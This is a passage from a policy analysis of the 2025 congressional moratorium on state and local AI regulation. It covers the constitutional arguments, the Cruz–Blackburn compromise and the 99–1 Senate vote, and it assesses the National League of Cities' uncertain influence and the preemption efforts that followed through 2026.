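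Hung concedes that the moratorium did not command states to do anything, but argues that barring states from regulating a field without setting federal rules for it raises the same concern. The article is less reliable on the provision itself. Hung discusses a "covered entity" and complains of missing definitions, but the House text does not use that term, and it defines AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems.

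The main dispute is over what *Murphy* requires. The Court said that valid preemption must regulate private actors or give them rights. Just Security argued that the moratorium did neither and was "not a close case". It said the Airline Deregulation Act, which also forbids certain state laws, is different because it sits within a comprehensive federal scheme for airlines.

Riggs took the opposite view in *Moratoria After Murphy*. Riggs, a Yale law student, thought broad preemption without federal standards was a bad idea, but argued that the moratorium could be read as giving people and companies a right not to be subject to state AI laws. The Court had warned in *Murphy* against putting too much weight on a clause's wording, and it has never struck down an express preemption clause for lacking a federal scheme. Existing precedent seems to favor Riggs. As Hung notes, however, the Court has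 never directly considered a law that suspends state authority in a new field without replacing it, so a challenge to the House version would have had some chance of success.

The Senate version raised a different question, because Congress has more freedom when it attaches conditions to money, provided they are not coercive. Epstein Becker Green's *Algorithmic Supremacy* cites *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), in which the Court stopped Congress from threatening states' existing Medicaid funds to make them expand the program. BEAD is far smaller than Medicaid, and states could probably have refused a share of a new $500 million. Taking back grants already awarded looks more like the threat in the Medicaid case. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, doubted that a state's consent would be voluntary on those terms. The dispute between Cruz and Cantwell over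 how much money was at stake was therefore relevant to whether the condition was constitutional.

None of this gives cities much protection of their own. *Printz* shields local officials from federal orders, but a city gets its powers from its state, and the state can usually take them back. In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), which Hung cites only in passing, the Court let Missouri bar its cities from selling telecommunications services, even though federal law protected the ability of "any entity" to offer them. Under the Senate's condition, a city would have had no say over whether its state took the money.

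### Preemption by the states

State legislatures have themselves begun to limit local AI rules. The Local Solutions Support Center, which campaigns against state interference with local government, counted 12 such bills in nine states as of late April 2026, eight of them introduced that year. Its *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) lists two of the bills as moving, in Arizona and New Hampshire, and four as failed. Twelve is few compared with the nearly 850 bills on all subjects that the center classed as "abusive preemption" in its *2026 Mid-Session Trends in State Preemption* (2026). The center had not tracked AI bills before, so its count can't show a trend.

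Five of the 12 would create a "right to compute", and most of those follow a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts state legislation. Most would set a very high legal standard for any local action that restricts AI, and they define action to include a policy, fee, condition or test. That definition could cover the purchasing conditions and contract terms that the federal moratorium might not have affected.

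According to the center, an Illinois bill goes further by preempting all local regulation related to AI. It would also expressly deny cities their home rule powers, the authority over local affairs that the state constitution grants them, although the clause the center quotes concerns the processing of personal data. The joint letter would not help an Illinois city facing that bill, because it asked Congress to leave AI policy to "state and local governments" and did not address what should happen when the two disagree.

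## What part did the National League of Cities play in the 99–1 vote, and what did the vote settle?

The National League of Cities (NLC) joined the opposition to the moratorium, but nothing published so far shows that it changed a senator's vote. The outcome depended on a deal between two Republican senators, which collapsed hours before the Senate voted on July 1, 2025. The vote settled only one provision in one bill, and attempts to override state and local AI laws resumed within weeks.

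### The five-year compromise

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, opposed the moratorium before NLC and its partners wrote their joint letter. On June 18 she joined Cantwell and the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington to denounce it at a press briefing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025) reported. On June 29, three days after the joint letter, she agreed with Cruz on a replacement.

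Their compromise, printed in the Congressional Record as amendment 2602, cut the pause from ten years to five and applied it to states and political subdivisions that received some of the new $500 million. It also listed general laws they could keep enforcing, including laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. The last category mattered to Blackburn because Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects performers against AI imitations of their voices.

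The compromise partly supported both sides of the earlier dispute over BEAD money. A state that declined the new $500 million would have risked nothing under this text. But if a state accepted any of it and then enforced its AI laws, the Commerce Department could have taken back the state's existing grants, apparently including its older BEAD grants. The text left unclear whether a city that received none of the money could have kept enforcing its own ordinance after its state accepted a share.

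Most of the criticism concerned the requirement that general laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Institute for Law and AI argued that a comma's placement made this requirement apply to every law on the list. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so it would probably have failed the test, and Blackburn would have dropped her opposition without protecting the law she cared about. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* quotes this analysis along with objections from unions, songwriters and consumer groups. Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis attacked the same loophole on Bannon's show.

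On June 30, a coalition of over 130 organizations working on child safety and consumer protection (2025) wrote to the Senate to oppose the new text. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, complained that the two senators had drafted it without its input. Cantwell and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed an amendment to remove the whole provision.

Blackburn then abandoned the deal. Kohler (2025), in *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?*, quotes her as saying that "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" before Congress has passed its own laws on online privacy and children's safety, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. She described the laws she wanted as "federally preemptive", which left room for preemption once Congress had written its own protections.

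### Why 99–1 overstates the opposition

Cruz rose to speak at 4:04 a.m. on July 1, according to the log in the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). He told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that it "would have passed easily" if the other side had not backed out a couple of hours earlier. He withdrew the compromise and, because many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment to remove the provision. He proposed doing so by voice vote, which would have left no record of individual votes.

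Blackburn asked for a roll call. The full text of amendment 2814, which she offered with Cantwell, was "Strike section 40012." It removed the new $500 million and the condition on it. The Senate adopted the amendment 99–1 at 4:24 a.m. on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it. The Congressional Record lists the vote under June 30 because that day's session had not ended.

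Accounts differ slightly on who sponsored the amendment. In the Record, the clerk names only Blackburn and Cantwell when reporting it. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) adds Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* adds Collins and Markey.

The 99 senators who voted to strike the moratorium did not all hold the same view of federal and state power. By the time of the vote, a senator who favored preemption had little to gain from opposing the amendment, because Cruz had withdrawn the only alternative with a known agreement behind it and was himself voting to strike the moratorium. In the roll calls just before and after, proposals on Medicare and on wind and solar credits both failed 47–53 on party lines.

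Cruz had an obvious reason to say his deal would have passed, but others also thought it had a chance. Brown and O'Brien's Associated Press story, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, quotes the head of Common Sense Media as saying that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived". Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* also reports momentum for the compromise before Blackburn withdrew from it.

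Republicans held 53 seats and Vice President Vance could break a tie, so opponents of the compromise would have needed four Republicans even if every Democrat and independent had joined them. Blackburn could not be one of the four while she was its co-author. But Kohler described a collapse of Republican support, so Cruz's word "easily" may have been too strong. A close vote on the compromise seems more likely than one near 99–1.

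Opponents of preemption have since used the vote as a precedent. Matsui and other House members told congressional leaders in November 2025 that it had sent "a clear, bipartisan message", and Hung calls it a "clear rejection" of a decade-long moratorium. Those descriptions are fair for the ten-year version, but the vote is much weaker evidence of opposition to preemption in general, or even to a five-year pause, because the Senate never voted on Cruz and Blackburn's text.

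### Who else lobbied the Senate

The argument for NLC's influence rests on the joint letter's reach and timing. The six associations sent it five days before the vote on behalf of 50 states, 3,069 counties and 19,000 cities, so every senator's state included some of these governments. A Republican senator who paid little attention to a consumer group might well have listened to local officials.

The associations' complaint about the "likely absence of federal statutes" also resembles what Blackburn told the Senate. She said Congress had "proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology", while states had passed laws to protect children and performers. But she had opposed the moratorium since at least June 18. Three days after the joint letter, she made a deal with Cruz for a five-year pause, which she is unlikely to have done if the letter had persuaded her that a pause was unacceptable.

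Something probably changed her mind between the release of the compromise on June 29 and her withdrawal. During those hours, child safety, labor and creative industry groups attacked the new text, and the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) restated its opposition. No NLC statement on the compromise has come to light, and NLC's June letters could not have addressed it.

NLC was also one of many opponents of the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and more than 260 state lawmakers had written against it. The state lawmakers came from all 50 states, according to StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back federal proposal limit AI regulation*. Parents whose children had died because of online harms also appealed to lawmakers, according to the Associated Press story *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*, published by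 WCCB Charlotte.

The governors probably had more influence than the associations, because the votes in doubt were Republican and the governors were prominent Republicans. Local officials had less obvious leverage within the party, though some may have called their senators privately.

Accounts of the vote credit a variety of people:

- Cantwell's release, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, names the 17 governors, the 40 attorneys general, and groups "from the Heritage Foundation to the Center for American Progress".
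- Kohler points to Republican governors and the House Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative representatives.
- The law firm account in Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* credits attorneys general, civil rights advocates and some Republican senators.
- The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation ban left out of Trump agenda law* credits labor groups, state officials and child privacy advocates.
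- Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) refers to "extensive lawmaker and tech advocacy pushback". Route Fifty covers state and local government, so its reporters had more reason than most to notice a campaign by cities.

On the Senate floor, Blackburn regretted that she and Cruz had found no compromise to protect governors, state legislators, attorneys general and House members, but she did not mention mayors or councils. Cruz ridiculed city politicians who opposed the moratorium. He named Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, and Zohran Mamdani, then running for mayor of New York, among the people he said "hated the moratorium."

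No known senator's statement or news story cites NLC or the joint letter. On June 30, four days after the letter, Cantwell's staff collected comments from 13 groups in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, which quotes NCSL but not NLC. The list covered reactions to the compromise, so NLC may have been left out because it apparently said nothing that day. Cantwell's office also released letters from hundreds of organizations and officials on June 27 and 28, and the joint letter could have been among them.

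### What the associations claimed

NLC claimed little credit. Its July report on the budget law, which the New Hampshire Municipal Association reprinted in its *NLC REPORT*, lists "No AI Preemption" among the law's benefits for local governments. It says the Senate removed the moratorium "at the eleventh hour" and that "numerous organizations" opposed it, including state and local governments, consumer groups and the entertainment industry. NLC mentions its own part in one sentence, as one of the local government groups that had "raised concerns" about unintended consequences.

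In the report's key takeaways, NLC wrote more confidently about other subjects. It said "key outreach from local leaders across the country" had produced several wins, and it named the tax exemption for municipal bonds, a higher cap on the state and local tax deduction, and incentives for private investment. It did not name AI, though the list begins with "including", so NLC may have counted the moratorium's defeat as a win too. Even so, lobbying groups usually have a strong incentive to claim credit for a 99–1 victory, and NLC credited many parties.

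The National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO), which also signed the joint letter, made a slightly bolder claim. In an undated statement against an executive order on state AI laws, it wrote that it and other state and local associations had shared their concerns about the moratorium, "and Congress agreed". This describes the result correctly but does not establish that Congress acted because of the associations.

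Others emphasized their own role, and their accounts can't all be right about who mattered most. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders called the vote "a monumental win for Republican Governors". A 2026 release, Senator Mike Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, says the removal followed an appeal from his group of state legislators and credits Markey with leading the effort.

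NLC's participation is therefore well documented, but its effect on the vote is unproven. It helped show that local governments also opposed the moratorium, which may have made it harder for supporters to present the issue as a dispute between the technology industry and a few Democratic states. NLC may have played a larger role, since senators do not disclose every call they receive from mayors, but showing this would require evidence such as a senator's account of being persuaded or records of meetings with Blackburn's staff on June 30.

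### Preemption after the vote

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, three weeks after the vote. Panettieri (2025) warned in NLC's briefing for local officials, *Five Things Local Leaders Should Know about the American AI Action Plan*, that federal agencies could consider a state's AI rules when awarding money and limit funds to states whose rules they disliked. Local governments in those states could also be affected. This resembled the condition the Senate had just removed, except that federal agencies would apply it without a new act of Congress.

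Panettieri thought the plan could also lead to new limits on local authority through the Federal Communications Commission, which it told to examine whether state AI rules interfered with the commission's work under communications law. She was otherwise fairly positive, seeing that the plan might reduce unfunded federal mandates and that better standards for AI systems could help cities check the products they buy.

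In November, Republicans tried again to pass preemption through Congress. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported the effort on November 19, and NLC objected the same day to putting preemption in the annual defense bill. NLC had acted much more slowly in the spring.

The National League of Cities now wanted local leaders to decide how far to embrace both AI and "the data centers that support them". It had not raised data centers in its June case against the moratorium. Congress dropped the proposal from the defense bill, according to Moore. NLC's effect is no easier to establish here than in July, because state legislators and members of Congress were also fighting the proposal.

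President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11. The order told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left after states pay for broadband construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This condition was narrower than the BEAD condition that 99 senators had voted to strike less than six months earlier.

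NLC joined four other associations in asking Trump to reconsider on December 19. The group had changed since June:

| Association | June 26 letter | December 19 statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National League of Cities (NLC) | Yes | Yes |
| US Conference of Mayors | Yes | Yes |
| Council of State Governments | Yes | Yes |
| National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) | Yes | Yes |
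| National Association of Counties (NACo) | Yes | No |
| International City/County Management Association (ICMA) | Yes | No |
| National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) | No | Yes |

It is not known why NACo and ICMA were absent, and their absence does not show that either supported the order. In June, NLC and its partners had asked Congress to oppose any future preemption. The five associations still objected to the president's attempt, but they now also asked for a part in writing national policy. In the statement posted by NASCIO, they proposed an Intergovernmental AI Working Group and offered to help build "a strong, unified framework".

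### The 2026 bills

Congress returned to the subject on June 4, 2026, when Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would bar state and local governments from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to the National Association of Counties' *House Lawmakers Release Discussion Draft of Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would also create federal requirements, including audits of advanced AI systems.

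NACo noted that Blackburn had released her own discussion draft earlier in the year, "seeking to achieve similar outcomes". Blackburn, who had moved to strike the moratorium, was working on a federal framework, much as her 2025 explanation had suggested she would.

State lawmakers opposed the House draft within weeks, StateScoop reported in *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*. Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026) covered on July 23 in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill's preemption clause is narrower still. It would stop states from imposing new risk transparency, outside audit and incident reporting obligations on AI developers. It would not cover general laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, or state procurement.

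None of this had become law by early December 2026. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor. On November 19, Trahan published a new outline calling for "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would stay in force. Democrats take control of the House in January, and Broadband Breakfast expects the debate there to continue around that approach.

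NLC has no known position on the Great American AI Act or the FRONTIER Act, and its earlier statements suggest different positions. Read literally, the June 2025 joint letter commits NLC to opposing both bills. But in November 2025 NLC based its argument on the lack of a comprehensive federal framework, and a month later it offered to help build one. The FRONTIER Act would threaten much less of what cities do, because few cities regulate the companies that develop AI models, and the bill would leave states free to make rules for the employers, landlords and public agencies that use the models.
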